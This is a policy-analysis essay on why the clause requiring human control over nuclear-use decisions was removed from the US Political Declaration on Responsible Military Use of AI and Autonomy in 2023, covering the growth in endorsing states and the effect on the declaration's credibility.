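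Other changes may have been American ideas. The new sentence on using AI to protect civilians closely resembles a speech Stewart gave in Geneva in May 2023, in which she argued that AI could help strengthen legal protections for civilians. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* quotes the speech. The United States had an interest in presenting military AI as a way to improve compliance with the law of war, and the revision was an opportunity to get other governments to agree.

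In April 2023 the United States was still the only country backing the declaration. In *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, Depp (2023) urged it to seek support first from NATO and close allies such as Australia and Japan. He expected the nuclear norm to be relatively easy to agree on, since no country had said it wanted AI to control launches. Bonnie Jenkins was still promoting the clause in late September. VOA's *The Road to Responsible AI in the Military Arena* quotes her as saying, on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly, that "there has to be a human involved in any kind of nuclear employment". She wanted countries without nuclear weapons to adopt the principle too, because wider support would make it "a real norm for all countries".

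Jenkins gave the interview about five weeks before the first endorsements. Either the clause was still in the draft, or she was describing the published version while her negotiators were already discussing the clause's removal. The interview does not show which, but it makes it unlikely that the State Department had quietly lost interest in the clause over the summer. The survey that still counted twelve statements on 30 October adds little, because it could describe only the published text.

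Harris's announcement on 1 November coincided with the British government's AI Safety Summit. Kahn counts 31 endorsing states in the announcement and Steene and Jenks count 32, presumably because the higher figure includes the United States. The text seems to have been published a little later. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* reports that the State Department posted the announcement on 1 November and further details on 9 November. AGORA's policy database entry, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), also gives the date as 9 November. The public may therefore have known for about a week which states had endorsed the declaration without being able to see that it had changed.

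Official accounts of the new text did not point out the change. In its launch statement of 13 November, the U.S. State Department praised "ten concrete measures" but did not mention that the earlier version had contained twelve statements. Nine days later, Vergun listed all ten measures for the Pentagon and traced the declaration back to The Hague as though the text had not changed.

The most telling of these omissions is in the commentary by Steene and Jenks, which also appeared on 13 November. Steene helped develop the declaration and could be expected to know why the nuclear clause was removed. The commentary goes through the text paragraph by paragraph and explains choices as fine as why states should "minimize" bias rather than "eliminate" it, but it does not mention nuclear weapons or that an earlier version existed. Its stated aim was to promote the declaration, and officials promoting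 a text have little reason to dwell on what their government has just given up, so the omission is not evidence for any particular explanation.

This reticence continued into the spring of 2024. When a reporter asked Dean at his briefing about human decision-making and AI, he brought up nuclear weapons himself and cited the commitment the United States had made with Britain and France. He had already spent much of the briefing on the declaration and its ten rules, but he did not mention that it had once contained a similar commitment.

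## Why the clause was removed

Two published accounts explain the removal, both written by people outside the negotiations. In March 2024, Depp wrote that many of the signatories were reluctant "to legitimize, in their view, nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them", but he named no government or source. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) gave a different reason in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They reported that American consultations with allies had suggested that the whole subject of AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion".

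Those three quoted words are the closest thing to an official explanation in the public record. Su and colleagues cite two State Department documents for them, the February text and a speech by Bonnie Jenkins at the declaration's launch event on 13 November 2023. The February text predates the revision, so the phrase presumably comes from the speech. The paper does not make clear whether Jenkins gave it as the reason for the deletion or whether the researchers made that connection themselves. If she did, her speech was more open than the department's written launch statement, which did not mention the change.

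Even at face value, the phrase is vague. A government might want much more discussion because it rejects nuclear weapons, because it did not understand what "informing" covered, or because it would rather settle such matters inside NATO.

The two accounts also disagree about who hesitated. Depp refers to signatories, and later in the same article to "nonnuclear states", while Su and colleagues refer to allies. Of the 45 governments that the U.S. State Department listed in November 2023, about thirty had nuclear weapons or relied on an ally's, and only five (Austria, Ireland, Malawi, Malta and San Marino) belonged to the TPNW. If "many" signatories were reluctant, the reluctance must have extended well beyond the treaty's parties. If "allies" is literal, it excludes Austria and Ireland, because neither has a military alliance with the United States.

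Both accounts could be right if the hesitant governments included several umbrella states. Japan, for example, relies on American nuclear weapons and also campaigns for disarmament, so its diplomats might not have wanted to endorse a sentence about nuclear use. But neither account includes evidence that Japan or any other umbrella state objected.

Depp had no obvious motive to make excuses for the deletion. A year earlier he had expected governments to accept the nuclear norm easily, and he regretted its loss enough to urge Washington to pursue it elsewhere. He may have heard the explanation from someone involved, or he may have inferred it, since non-nuclear states have raised similar objections for decades and any specialist would think of it.

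### Official silence

Between January and July 2024, four senior American officials spoke publicly about the declaration, human control of nuclear weapons, or both, but none discussed the deleted clause. In January, at an event whose transcript CSIS published, the moderator asked Michael Horowitz about the declaration and then about AI in nuclear command. Horowitz, whom his university credits with writing the declaration, answered the second question by citing the Nuclear Posture Review and the joint commitment with Britain and France, and did not link the question to the declaration.

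Kimball and Giacomo interviewed Mallory Stewart for the Arms Control Association's magazine in April 2024 (*Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*). Most of their questions were about nuclear weapons and a few were about the declaration, but they did not ask about the removal of the nuclear weapons clause.

In May a Japanese reporter asked Paul Dean whether he saw any chance of controlling AI's use in nuclear command and control. According to the U.S. State Department transcript, Dean described the declaration at length and then moved on to Russia and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals. In July, Alexandra Bell, the State Department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear affairs, addressed a meeting in Geneva on new technologies in nuclear decision-making. In *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*,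 Bell (2024) quoted the sentence from the joint working paper of 29 July 2022 in full and called it essential to draw "this clear red line". She did not mention that the State Department had previously asked every state to adopt it.

This is weak evidence, because nobody on these occasions asked directly why the clause had disappeared, and officials seldom volunteer that they have lost a point in negotiation. The silence of the other endorsing governments is slightly stronger evidence. A government that had forced the clause out on principle would have had reason to tell its voters, particularly in Austria or Ireland, which have both campaigned for nuclear disarmament, but no such statement seems to exist. However, diplomats keep negotiations confidential, and an endorsing government had little to gain by embarrassing Washington in the week of the launch.

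### The objection that the clause would legitimise nuclear weapons

Depp states the objection briefly, but it has several steps. The first is the claim that no use of nuclear weapons could be acceptable. The TPNW's parties based their treaty on this claim, and at their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, they declared that any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons violates international law. The International Committee of the Red Cross came close to this view when it told a UN committee that it was "extremely doubtful" that anyone could use nuclear weapons in accordance with humanitarian law, as quoted by Su and colleagues. It made this statement on 11 October 2023, three weeks before Vice President Harris announced the first endorsements.

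A rule about how to do something properly implies that it can be done properly. Suppose a group of governments proposed a guideline requiring a senior officer to approve every session of torture in person. It might make torture rarer, but a government that rejected torture altogether would still refuse to sign, because the guideline treats torture as something officials can do well or badly.

The wording of the nuclear clause made this inference easier. The word "sovereign" added no duty, but an abolitionist could read "sovereign decisions" as a state's right to decide on nuclear war. The sentence also came from a paper by three nuclear powers about the "responsible practices" of nuclear-weapon states. Bell told the Geneva meeting that the three governments had acknowledged in that paper a special duty to be "responsible custodians" of their weapons while working towards conditions for eliminating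 them. Governments that think no one can keep nuclear weapons responsibly would object to the first half of that pledge.

A government that endorsed the February text would also have adopted the rule as its own and joined the United States in telling other countries how to handle decisions on nuclear use. TPNW parties had a legal worry as well, since their treaty forbids them to assist or encourage anyone to do what it bans. It would be hard to argue that a call for human control encourages the use of nuclear weapons, but a foreign ministry under pressure to endorse a text by a given date might prefer to avoid the argument.

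If dozens of non-nuclear states endorse a rule for nuclear decision-making, the nuclear powers can cite the endorsements as evidence that most of the world accepts nuclear weapons. The TPNW's supporters had reason to be suspicious, because the United States opposed their treaty. At the May briefing, a reporter asked Dean what he would tell Australia as it considered joining it. He replied that he understood the frustration with the pace of disarmament but that there were "no shortcuts".

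These steps are reconstructed from the treaty parties' general position. No TPNW government seems to have publicly applied the argument to the American declaration.

The usual reply is that reducing a danger does not mean endorsing its source. Governments that deplore war still agree on how armies must treat prisoners, and nobody takes the Geneva Conventions as approval of war. Some abolitionist states already apply this reasoning to nuclear weapons. Chile, Malaysia, New Zealand and Nigeria, all TPNW parties, have campaigned at the United Nations for the nuclear powers to take their weapons off high alert. New Zealand has not legitimised the weapons by asking for a rule on how they are kept. Bell argued more simply that reducing nuclear risks was in everyone's interests, including those of states without the weapons. A war that began with a faulty warning program would also harm countries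 that had declined to endorse a rule against it.

An objector can answer that taking weapons off alert makes them harder to use, which is a step towards giving them up, whereas human control leaves an arsenal just as usable and makes it look safer. This distinction has some merit, but it does not support the broad claim that agreeing to any constraint on nuclear weapons legitimises them. A narrower complaint remains, that this particular sentence sounded like approval because it included the word "sovereign" and did not mention disarmament.

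If the narrower complaint, about legitimacy, had been the only difficulty, the drafters might have saved the nuclear clause by adding that it was "without prejudice" to disarmament. Diplomats often use this phrase to protect a larger aim, and it appears elsewhere in the November text. In the version that Steene and Jenks reproduce, the endorsing states promise to promote the measures elsewhere "without prejudice to ongoing discussions on related subjects". The negotiators deleted the nuclear clause instead, perhaps because they were short of time, because some governments had other objections, or because Washington did not think the clause was worth a longer negotiation.

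### Four other explanations

The clause's irrelevance to states without nuclear weapons was probably not the main reason for its removal. Most endorsing states have no such weapons, and some may have seen no reason to sign a rule about them, though no government is on record as saying so. But if that were the main reason, the negotiators would presumably have cut other measures that many endorsers had little use for, and they did not. San Marino, whose armed forces are largely ceremonial, endorsed a measure on senior oversight of high-consequence weapons. Governments can easily endorse a rule that doesn't affect them, so irrelevance alone would give them little reason to demand its deletion.

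The subject is not obviously irrelevant to states without nuclear weapons. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that AI-enabled conventional weapons could help even these states threaten an adversary's nuclear command systems. They also report that governments with and without nuclear weapons worry about the reliability of AI in those systems. Irrelevance probably played a smaller part in the clause's removal, by leaving few governments with a reason to fight for it once someone else objected.

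Another possibility is that Washington or its partners thought the clause belonged in NPT meetings or in talks among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, known as the P5. If so, one would expect the United States to take the pledge to those forums, and it did. Bell recalled that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had proposed in 2023 that the five commit to keeping a human in the loop for nuclear command and control. Dean said in May 2024 that a matching statement from China and Russia would be welcome "in a P5 context", and Horowitz had already invited "all nuclear-armed states" to make the commitment. Jenkins had asked non-nuclear states to join in as well in September 2023, but Dean and Horowitz did not. This change of audience is suggestive, but officials would have talked the same way if the clause had been dropped for some other reason. Depp also recommended the P5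 talks as the best place to revive the provision, but did not give them as the reason for its removal.

The timing fits this explanation badly. Sullivan made his proposal in June 2023, and Jenkins was still arguing for a universal norm more than three months later, so Washington evidently saw no conflict between the two efforts. The P5 talks were also unlikely to produce agreement. In the spring of 2024 the five were meeting only at expert level, with Russia in the chair, and in July Bell reported that they had not reached consensus on Sullivan's proposals. The documents show that American officials took the pledge to the P5 after the clause was dropped, but they provide only rather weak support for the inference that officials dropped it for that purpose.

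The timing better fits a trade in which the State Department gave up the clause to win endorsements before the November launch. Depp comes close to saying this in his conclusion, where he writes that the negotiators had to remove important provisions on nuclear safety to achieve so much agreement. The other evidence is circumstantial, but there is a fair amount of it. No government had publicly endorsed the declaration while the clause was in the published text. Jenkins was still defending the clause about five weeks before Harris spoke in London. Harris was able to announce 31 endorsing states, and the list grew to 45 in under two weeks. The negotiators had made other concessions on wording, including deleting the phrase about human judgment.

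The sudden rise in endorsements is weaker evidence than it seems, because governments could hardly have endorsed a text that was still being negotiated, and they would probably have coordinated their announcements whatever it contained. Better evidence would be an October 2023 draft that still included the clause, or a government's admission that it had made the deletion a condition of endorsing, but neither has come to light.

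Washington would have given up little in such a trade. The United States, Britain and France had all made the same pledge in 2022 and were keeping it. Russia and China had shown no sign of endorsing an American declaration, with or without the clause. The clause would have applied mostly to governments without nuclear weapons, and Depp concedes that removing it will not significantly affect American policy.

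The endorsements mattered for more than their number. Dean told reporters that the United States had set out "quite intentionally" to build a diverse coalition, and he was pleased that it had members from every UN regional group. Austria was particularly useful because it was a leading advocate of binding rules on autonomous weapons, so its endorsement was a good answer to the charge that the declaration was meant to undermine a treaty. By April 2024 Austria was chairing one of the declaration's working groups, and Stewart told Kimball and Giacomo that her side was "really excited about that". These are reasons Washington might have listened if Austria had asked for the clause to be removed, but they do not show that it asked.

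A more cynical explanation, which is entirely inferred, is that Washington wanted more freedom to use AI in its own nuclear forces. A government with that motive should have stopped repeating the pledge, or at least declined to renew it elsewhere. Instead, Horowitz told the CSIS audience that the commitment was now "enshrined" in Pentagon policy, and at a meeting in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi stressed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The clause would also have done little to restrict the use of AI, since it left each government to decide which actions were critical.

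One detail does support the cynics. In 2024 Dean, and once Horowitz, left out "informing" when summarising the commitment. If officials had come to regret that word, they would have found it convenient to lose the clause. But Bell quoted the whole sentence, including "informing", two months after Dean's briefing.

### The same sentence in Seoul

In September 2024, ten months after the declaration's launch, the second REAIM summit met in Seoul and adopted a non-binding Blueprint for Action. Su and colleagues quote the passage in which its supporters recognised a crucial need for human control over nuclear decisions. The passage is identical to the February clause from "maintain" to "employment", including the word "sovereign".

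About 60 governments endorsed the Blueprint. Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons* reported nearly 60, while Su and colleagues counted more than 60 from the organisers' list. Four of them had nuclear weapons: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. The other fifty or more had none, yet they accepted a sentence that non-nuclear states had supposedly found unacceptable less than a year before. China took part but did not sign, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. Russia was not invited. According to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*, Beijing has generally avoided direct official statements on the subject, so its refusal is poor evidence of what other states thought of the wording.

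The full sentence from the Blueprint would make Seoul a sharper test of the legitimation objection. Su and colleagues end their quotation at "employment", but the sentence may go on to preserve the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. Such a rider would be good evidence for Depp, because it would mean that somebody in Seoul had raised his objection and that the drafters had answered it with the kind of phrase the American negotiators did not use. Without a rider, governments would have accepted the same words they were said to have rejected on principle.

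The other open question is how many TPNW parties endorsed both texts. Only five governments on the November 2023 list are TPNW parties: Austria, Ireland, Malawi, Malta and San Marino. Su and colleagues name only the nuclear-armed endorsers of the Blueprint, so it is unclear how many of the five endorsed it. If even Austria or Ireland is on the Seoul list, the objection was never absolute, and a change of wording or setting could overcome it. If none of the five endorsed the Blueprint, Depp's explanation would look considerably stronger, although five governments would still be weak support for "many of the signatories".

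The sentence was easier to accept in Seoul because the drafting differed slightly. The February text had set out what states should do, and each endorsing government would have had to apply that to itself. In Seoul, governments recognised a need, and a country without nuclear weapons could treat the sentence as a demand on the countries that had them. An abolitionist would be more comfortable with that.

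The summit's hosts probably helped a little. South Korea organised it with Britain, Singapore, the Netherlands and Kenya, and the United States was one endorser among many. The declaration had been an American project from the start, so joining it in 2023 could look like signing up to American nuclear policy. But none of the five hosts belonged to the TPNW, and three were nuclear-armed or under the American nuclear umbrella, so they had no special standing with abolitionists.

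The type of document seems to have mattered more. Endorsing governments promise to implement the declaration's measures, so a NATO ally with nuclear-capable aircraft could not have ignored the clause's undefined terms. The Blueprint was a summit text with much less follow-up, and a government could accept a vague sentence in it with few consequences. Reuters called the Blueprint "modest" in a report carried by ThePrint. The same report allows a rough comparison with the next summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a commitment to 20 principles. The researcher Yasmin Afina said that some were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Much else had changed by then, so concreteness alone can't explain the lower number.

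By September 2024, governments had also had ten more months to get used to the idea, which roughly fits the explanation that the subject only needed "much more discussion". However, the discussion does not seem to have made the sentence much clearer. Su, Wan and colleagues found in October 2025 that states broadly agreed on human control in nuclear decision-making but had yet to define which actions must remain under it.

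### How likely each explanation is

The State Department very likely dropped the clause because it expected more governments to endorse the declaration without it. Of the possible explanations, this one deserves the most confidence. Jenkins's late defence of the clause, the timing of the launch and both published accounts are consistent with it, and the United States showed that it did not object to the wording by endorsing the sentence in Seoul. The explanation is incomplete, though, because it does not cover what the other governments disliked about the clause.

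The other half of the explanation is probably that governments were reluctant to take on a practical rule about nuclear use, and their reasons may have differed. It is more likely than not that some worried about legitimising nuclear weapons, since this is the only specific motive anyone has reported and it fits what TPNW parties say about these weapons in general. Depp's full claim, that *many* signatories objected on this ground, is less certain, because few TPNW parties were on the launch list and some 60 governments accepted the same words within a year. Two or three determined objectors would have produced the same result if many other governments did not care. Clear evidence of a disarmament rider in the Blueprint would strengthen the case for this motive, though it would not show how many governments had asked for the rider.

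Some allies probably said that the subject needed more discussion, as Su and colleagues report, but this may have been a polite way of raising one of the other objections. Washington may have removed the clause partly to pursue it through the NPT or the P5 instead, but this is unlikely to have been the main reason, because American officials had pursued the pledge in both settings before the deletion and later endorsed it outside both, in Seoul. It is also unlikely that governments wanted the clause removed because it was irrelevant to them, since dozens without nuclear weapons later endorsed the same sentence.

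The least likely explanation is that the United States removed the clause to gain more freedom over its own nuclear forces. This is very unlikely because Jenkins had publicly defended the clause in September 2023, two months before its removal, and the United States endorsed it again in 2024.

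## Which states endorsed the declaration, and what it no longer covered

The State Department may have dropped the nuclear clause to win endorsements. The number of endorsing states rose from one to 46 in the first half of November 2023, and to about 58 a year later. The declaration still covered the same range of military AI, but it did not commit the new members to keeping people in control of decisions on nuclear use.

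### How the membership grew

Published totals differ, mostly because some include the United States and some do not. The figure for spring 2024 is the least certain. *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin, gives 54 endorsing states, and Mallory Stewart used the same number in her interview with Kimball and Giacomo. In May, however, Paul Dean told reporters that "we and now 54 partners" had endorsed the text, which would make 55, but then spoke repeatedly of a group of 54 countries. Breaking Defense had reported 53 members just before the March meeting, up from 46 in November, and specified that the November figure included the United States. The total was therefore most likely 54 including the United States, and Dean probably misspoke when he said "54 partners".

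| Date | Endorsing states, counting the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of October 2023 | 1 | Depp |
| 1 November 2023 | 32 | Steene and Jenks; Kahn gives 31 without the United States |
| 13 November 2023 | 46 | U.S. State Department |
| 21 January 2024 | 49 or 50 | Kahn |
| Mid-March 2024 | 53 | Breaking Defense |
| 19–20 March 2024 | 54 | Akin |
| 27 November 2024 | 58 or 59 | Penn Global |

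The last figure comes from the State Department's website, and it is unclear whether it includes the United States. It is consistent with the figure of almost 60 that Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, had given a month earlier in DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024).

Thirty-one governments endorsed the declaration on the first day and another 14 over the next twelve days, but only 12 or 13 more joined in the following year.

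### Who joined

The State Department's release of 13 November 2023 lists every member as of that date. The table groups them by alliance and treaty membership. This grouping is a guide to their nuclear policies, but not to their reasons for endorsing the declaration. The right-hand column adds the later members that Depp, Breaking Defense and DefenseScoop name.

| Group | Members on 13 November 2023 | Known later members |
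|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed states | 3: the United States, Britain, France | Israel |
| Umbrella states | 29: Australia, Japan, South Korea and 26 NATO members | None |
| TPNW parties | 5: Austria, Ireland, Malawi, Malta, San Marino | Dominican Republic, New Zealand, Panama |
| Others | 9: Armenia, Cyprus, Georgia, Kosovo, Liberia, Libya, Morocco, Singapore, Sweden | Bahrain, Ethiopia, Ukraine |

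None of these articles names the remaining five or six members, who joined by November 2024. Two of the classifications are debatable. Sweden became an umbrella state when it joined NATO in March 2024, and Armenia was still formally a member of a Russian-led alliance, though its ties to the alliance were weak by then.

In March 2024, at least 33 of the declaration's 54 members belonged to NATO or were American treaty allies in the Pacific. A senior State Department official told Breaking Defense that month that the membership was not a "usual suspects" list from the United States and NATO, which was a generous description. Additions after the November list did make the group more varied. That list had no member from Latin America or the Caribbean, whereas Kahn found all five of the UN's regional groups represented by January.

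Many countries with advanced technology joined the declaration, but hardly any of the governments that American planners worry about did. The South China Morning Post counted Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea among the leading AI developers that had joined by mid-November, and noted that China had not. Breaking Defense's list of absentees in March also included Russia, Iran, North Korea, India and most Arab and Muslim-majority countries.

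### Israel and the share of the world's warheads

Israel must have joined the declaration between late March and late October 2024. Depp wrote on 26 March that it had not signed, but DefenseScoop, which compared archived copies of the State Department's website, named it among the latest members on 29 October. Penn Global also lists it as a member in November of that year. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, Israel confirmed that it had "recently endorsed" the declaration.

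The submission gives some idea of what Israel thought it had endorsed. It repeats several of the declaration's measures nearly word for word, including those on legal reviews, appropriate care and oversight by senior officials. It leaves out the measures on testing, training and automation bias, though it presents its list as a selection. It does not mention nuclear weapons.

With Israel, four of the nine nuclear-armed states had endorsed the declaration. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that there were 12,187 nuclear warheads worldwide in January 2026. The United States had 5,042 of them, France 370 and Britain 225, for a total of 5,637, or 46 per cent. Israel's estimated 90 warheads raise the total to 5,727, or 47 per cent.

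These totals include retired warheads waiting for dismantlement. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that about 9,745 warheads are in military stockpiles, where armed forces could use them. The four endorsing states hold 4,305 of these, or 44 per cent. They also hold 2,170 of the 4,012 warheads already deployed with missiles and aircraft, or 54 per cent.

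However it is counted, the share is large almost entirely because the United States alone has 41 per cent of all warheads. The declaration put none of the endorsing states' weapons under a new rule on human control. The 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France already covered their warheads, and the text that Israel endorsed contained no such rule. The percentages show how much of the world's arsenal belonged to endorsing governments, not how much of it the declaration made safer.

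### What the members no longer promised

The ten November measures are best read as still applying to software in nuclear forces. The removed clause was the only rule in the February list written for one particular use of AI. In his briefing, Dean called the remaining measures "meta rules" and said they were not specific to any technology or application.

How much the clause's removal left uncovered depends on what AI does in nuclear forces today. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) consider it clear that AI now contributes to many nuclear command systems, despite the secrecy around them. They say it is assumed to be used mainly for support work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, simulating crises for training and routinely monitoring the forces. They contrast this with high-risk uses in launch authority, targeting and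 advice to leaders in a crisis.

The November text covers, for example, a program that predicts when a part in a missile launcher will fail. Its makers must define its purpose and test it, and its users must know its limits. The February clause would have added little here, because a maintenance forecast is rarely critical to a decision on nuclear use, but it would have added a good deal for a program that advised a president on which targets to strike. If the common assumption about current systems is right, the November text still covers most of what AI does in nuclear forces now, and the members gave up a promise that mainly concerned what AI might do later.

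That is a loss, because a government can more easily rule out a use before its armed forces depend on it. Some of the pressure to adopt such uses comes from the hope that military AI could give decision-makers better information faster and so help avoid unintended escalation. The United States has promoted this hope, including in a fact sheet quoted by Steene and Jenks. In a nuclear crisis, supplying that information would have fallen under the word "informing" in the clause.

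### The first meeting of the endorsing states

The endorsing states could have restored the nuclear weapons clause. In the declaration's closing commitments, which Steene and Jenks reproduce, they promise to refine the measures or "establish additional measures" that they find appropriate. Their first opportunity was a closed plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland's College Park campus.

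Akin counts 161 participants from 60 countries. Stewart told Kimball and Giacomo that 14 states came as observers. If the 60 countries include those observers, 46 of the 54 members attended, slightly more than the 42 a State Department official had been sure of beforehand. The delegates were military officers and civilians. The official thought the invitations had already been useful because they forced governments to work out which of their agencies dealt with military AI.

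The agenda was broad, covering unmanned weapons, battle networks, generative AI and back-office software for logistics, maintenance and personnel, according to Breaking Defense. The delegates planned three working groups. The United States and Bahrain were to lead one on assurance, which Stewart described as technical measures to establish justified confidence that AI is reliable. Canada and Portugal took the one on accountability, and Austria chaired the third. The State Department wanted other members to host a plenary every year, with workshops and wargames in between.

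No published account of the plenary or its working groups mentions nuclear weapons. The meeting was closed, so somebody may have raised them, but there is no sign that any member proposed a new nuclear measure or that any group was assigned the subject. The assurance group's work was the most relevant, since better methods of testing AI would also help the engineers who build warning systems. But the group would have had no obvious reason to discuss who must check an alert before a leader sees it.

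This was a poor setting for reviving the clause because reopening the text four months after its launch would have put the new membership at risk, and Austria, one of five states with a leading role, was a TPNW party. In January, Kahn had recommended a separate commitment by the nuclear powers, which she thought might be "an easy win" because three of them already followed the rule. Depp preferred to use the P5 talks.

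### Who would have been newly committed

Of the 46 states that endorsed the declaration, only the United States, Britain and France had nuclear weapons, and all three had already made the commitment in the removed clause in 2022. If the clause had stayed and the same states had still endorsed the declaration, those three would have repeated their commitment and the other 43 would have made it for the first time.

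For most of the 43, the clause would have had no practical effect. The exceptions are the few NATO members whose air forces train to deliver American nuclear bombs, generally understood to include Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. This group may grow. SIPRI reports that several European states, including Germany, indicated in 2025 that they wanted similar arrangements with France and Britain, and that President Emmanuel Macron said in March 2026 that France was already in talks with Germany and Britain. If more countries help carry out nuclear missions, a rule on "executing" nuclear decisions would affect more of the declaration's members than it would have in 2023.

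Israel is the only nuclear-armed state that the clause might have newly committed to human control of nuclear weapons. When Depp wrote in March 2024, Israel had made no statement on the subject. It holds about 90 warheads, less than one per cent of the world's total, but it would have been the first nuclear-armed state outside the original three to accept the rule.

Israel would probably have been slower to join if the declaration had kept the nuclear weapons clause, and it might have stayed out. It took at least four and a half months to endorse even the version without the clause. Endorsing states also promise to release appropriate information about how they carry out the measures, and a government that will not discuss its arsenal would not welcome questions about who controls it. Israel could still have joined without admitting that it had nuclear weapons, because the clause applied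 to states in general and dozens of countries without nuclear weapons would have signed it too.

China, Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea, which hold the remaining 53 per cent of warheads, were not going to be bound by the declaration with or without the nuclear clause. They declined to join the version without it, so the clause cannot have been the only reason they stayed out. It was probably no obstacle for Pakistan, which endorsed the same sentence in Seoul in September 2024.

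The main gain from keeping the clause would therefore have been political. Washington could have told Moscow and Beijing that more than forty governments without nuclear weapons, and not just three nuclear-armed rivals, expected human control. Depp saw some value in this kind of pressure. He suggested that if China and Russia refused to join the 2022 pledge, the three governments behind it should promote it among other NPT members. Russia and China might have taken little notice of endorsers such as San Marino and Malawi. Much of the same support for human control came anyway in Seoul ten months after the launch, though in a looser form.

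### Whether the removal bought endorsements

The rise from one member to 46 in two weeks is consistent with the clause having been the obstacle, but other changes may also have contributed. The negotiators had revised much of the other wording, and governments had two occasions to aim for, the summit in Britain at the start of November and the launch event in the middle of the month. The United States also hosted Asian and Pacific leaders in San Francisco in the week of the launch, with AI prominent on the agenda, according to the South China Morning Post.

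Endorsements after the launch are more informative, because the wording was fixed by then. Another 12 or 13 states joined over the next year without further concessions on the text. Depp credits American diplomacy with nearly doubling the original 31 endorsers by March 2024. Time and persuasion were evidently enough to bring in some governments.

The absence of Norway and the Philippines also suggests that removing the clause did not have a large effect on endorsements. Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent, and the Philippines is a party to the TPNW. The clause was gone by November 2023, but neither state had endorsed the declaration by late March 2024, when Depp was still urging Washington to make both a top priority, so something other than the clause was delaying them.

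If the objection was that the clause legitimised nuclear weapons, removing it should have increased support most among the TPNW's parties. Of the roughly seventy parties at the time, five endorsed the declaration at its launch, and three more are known to have joined within a year. Most of the governments with the clearest reason to dislike the clause therefore did not endorse the declaration even after the clause was removed. Some wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and others may have had little interest in any American initiative.

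Austria is perhaps the government most likely to have been won over by the removal, since it is among the most active supporters of the TPNW. But it may have had other reasons, such as the deletion of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Stewart also told Kimball and Giacomo that the United States had supported Austria's resolution on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. This may have made it easier for Austria to support an American text in return, though nobody has said there was such a bargain.

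If all five TPNW parties at the launch had refused the clause, the declaration would have started with 41 members instead of 46. Each government endorses it separately, so five refusals would not have blocked the others. The declaration would have lost many more endorsements only if a good number of umbrella states had also refused, and none is known to have objected.

Removing the clause probably brought in a few governments and may have let others decide in time for the launch, but it is unlikely to account for most of the 45 endorsements. The State Department could reasonably have expected the removal to attract more endorsements, even if only a handful depended on it.

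## What the removal did to the declaration's credibility

The State Department probably gained a few endorsements by removing the nuclear clause. The removal may also have made the declaration less convincing as a safety measure, cast doubt on the American pledge to maintain human control of nuclear weapons, or made it harder to ask Russia and China for the same pledge.

### The declaration as a safety measure

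Critics called the declaration weak while the nuclear clause was still in it. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked its commitments among the weakest that any state had proposed in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The campaign's main complaint was that the declaration did not ban any system, even one that targets people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and set no limits on how long a weapon could operate or over what area. The campaign also pointed out that the United States had gone further in a written proposal with Australia, Canada, Japan, Britain and South Korea, which accepted that states must prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

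Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association was kinder, calling the principles "comprehensive and commendable," but in the same statement he complained that states could violate them with impunity.

Neither organisation mentioned the nuclear clause. They evidently did not think it made up for the declaration's other faults, and removing it did not change their main objections. Neither the February 2023 version nor the November version included bans, inspections or penalties.

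The removal made it harder to answer the complaint that the declaration draws no lines. A defender of the February text could have pointed to the nuclear clause, which required people to stay in control of one specific activity. The word "critical" made that line vague, but the November text has nothing comparable.

The silence about the change probably did some damage too. Outsiders can hardly hold states to their promises if the sponsor drops a commitment between two published versions without saying so. In Washington's defence, no other government had endorsed the February text, so none went back on its word, and the United States kept its own commitment elsewhere. But people who later noticed the change had no official explanation for it. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech to an assembly of Nobel laureates, Arms Control Association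 head Daryl Kimball listed the declaration among the inadequate responses to AI in nuclear systems. He said the effort had "dropped references to AI and nuclear weapons and human control". He did not say why, so his listeners could only conclude that the text had become weaker.

Restoring the clause would not have satisfied Kimball, who considers a human in the loop necessary but "clearly insufficient". He wants AI used for early warning to be physically disconnected from launch authority, and opposes using AI-assisted software to select nuclear targets. The February clause would have permitted AI in both roles as long as people controlled it.

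Depp thought the loss of the declaration's only rule on AI in nuclear command was serious, and far more important than the other changes to the text. He reasoned that this is among the technology's most consequential uses and that the clause would have limited the endorsing states' freedom to take "unnecessarily dangerous actions". But he also argued in the same article that talking only to governments that already agree does little to change their behaviour. By that standard, the clause would have achieved little among the states that had endorsed the declaration when he was writing, since the only three with nuclear weapons had already made the pledge in 2022.

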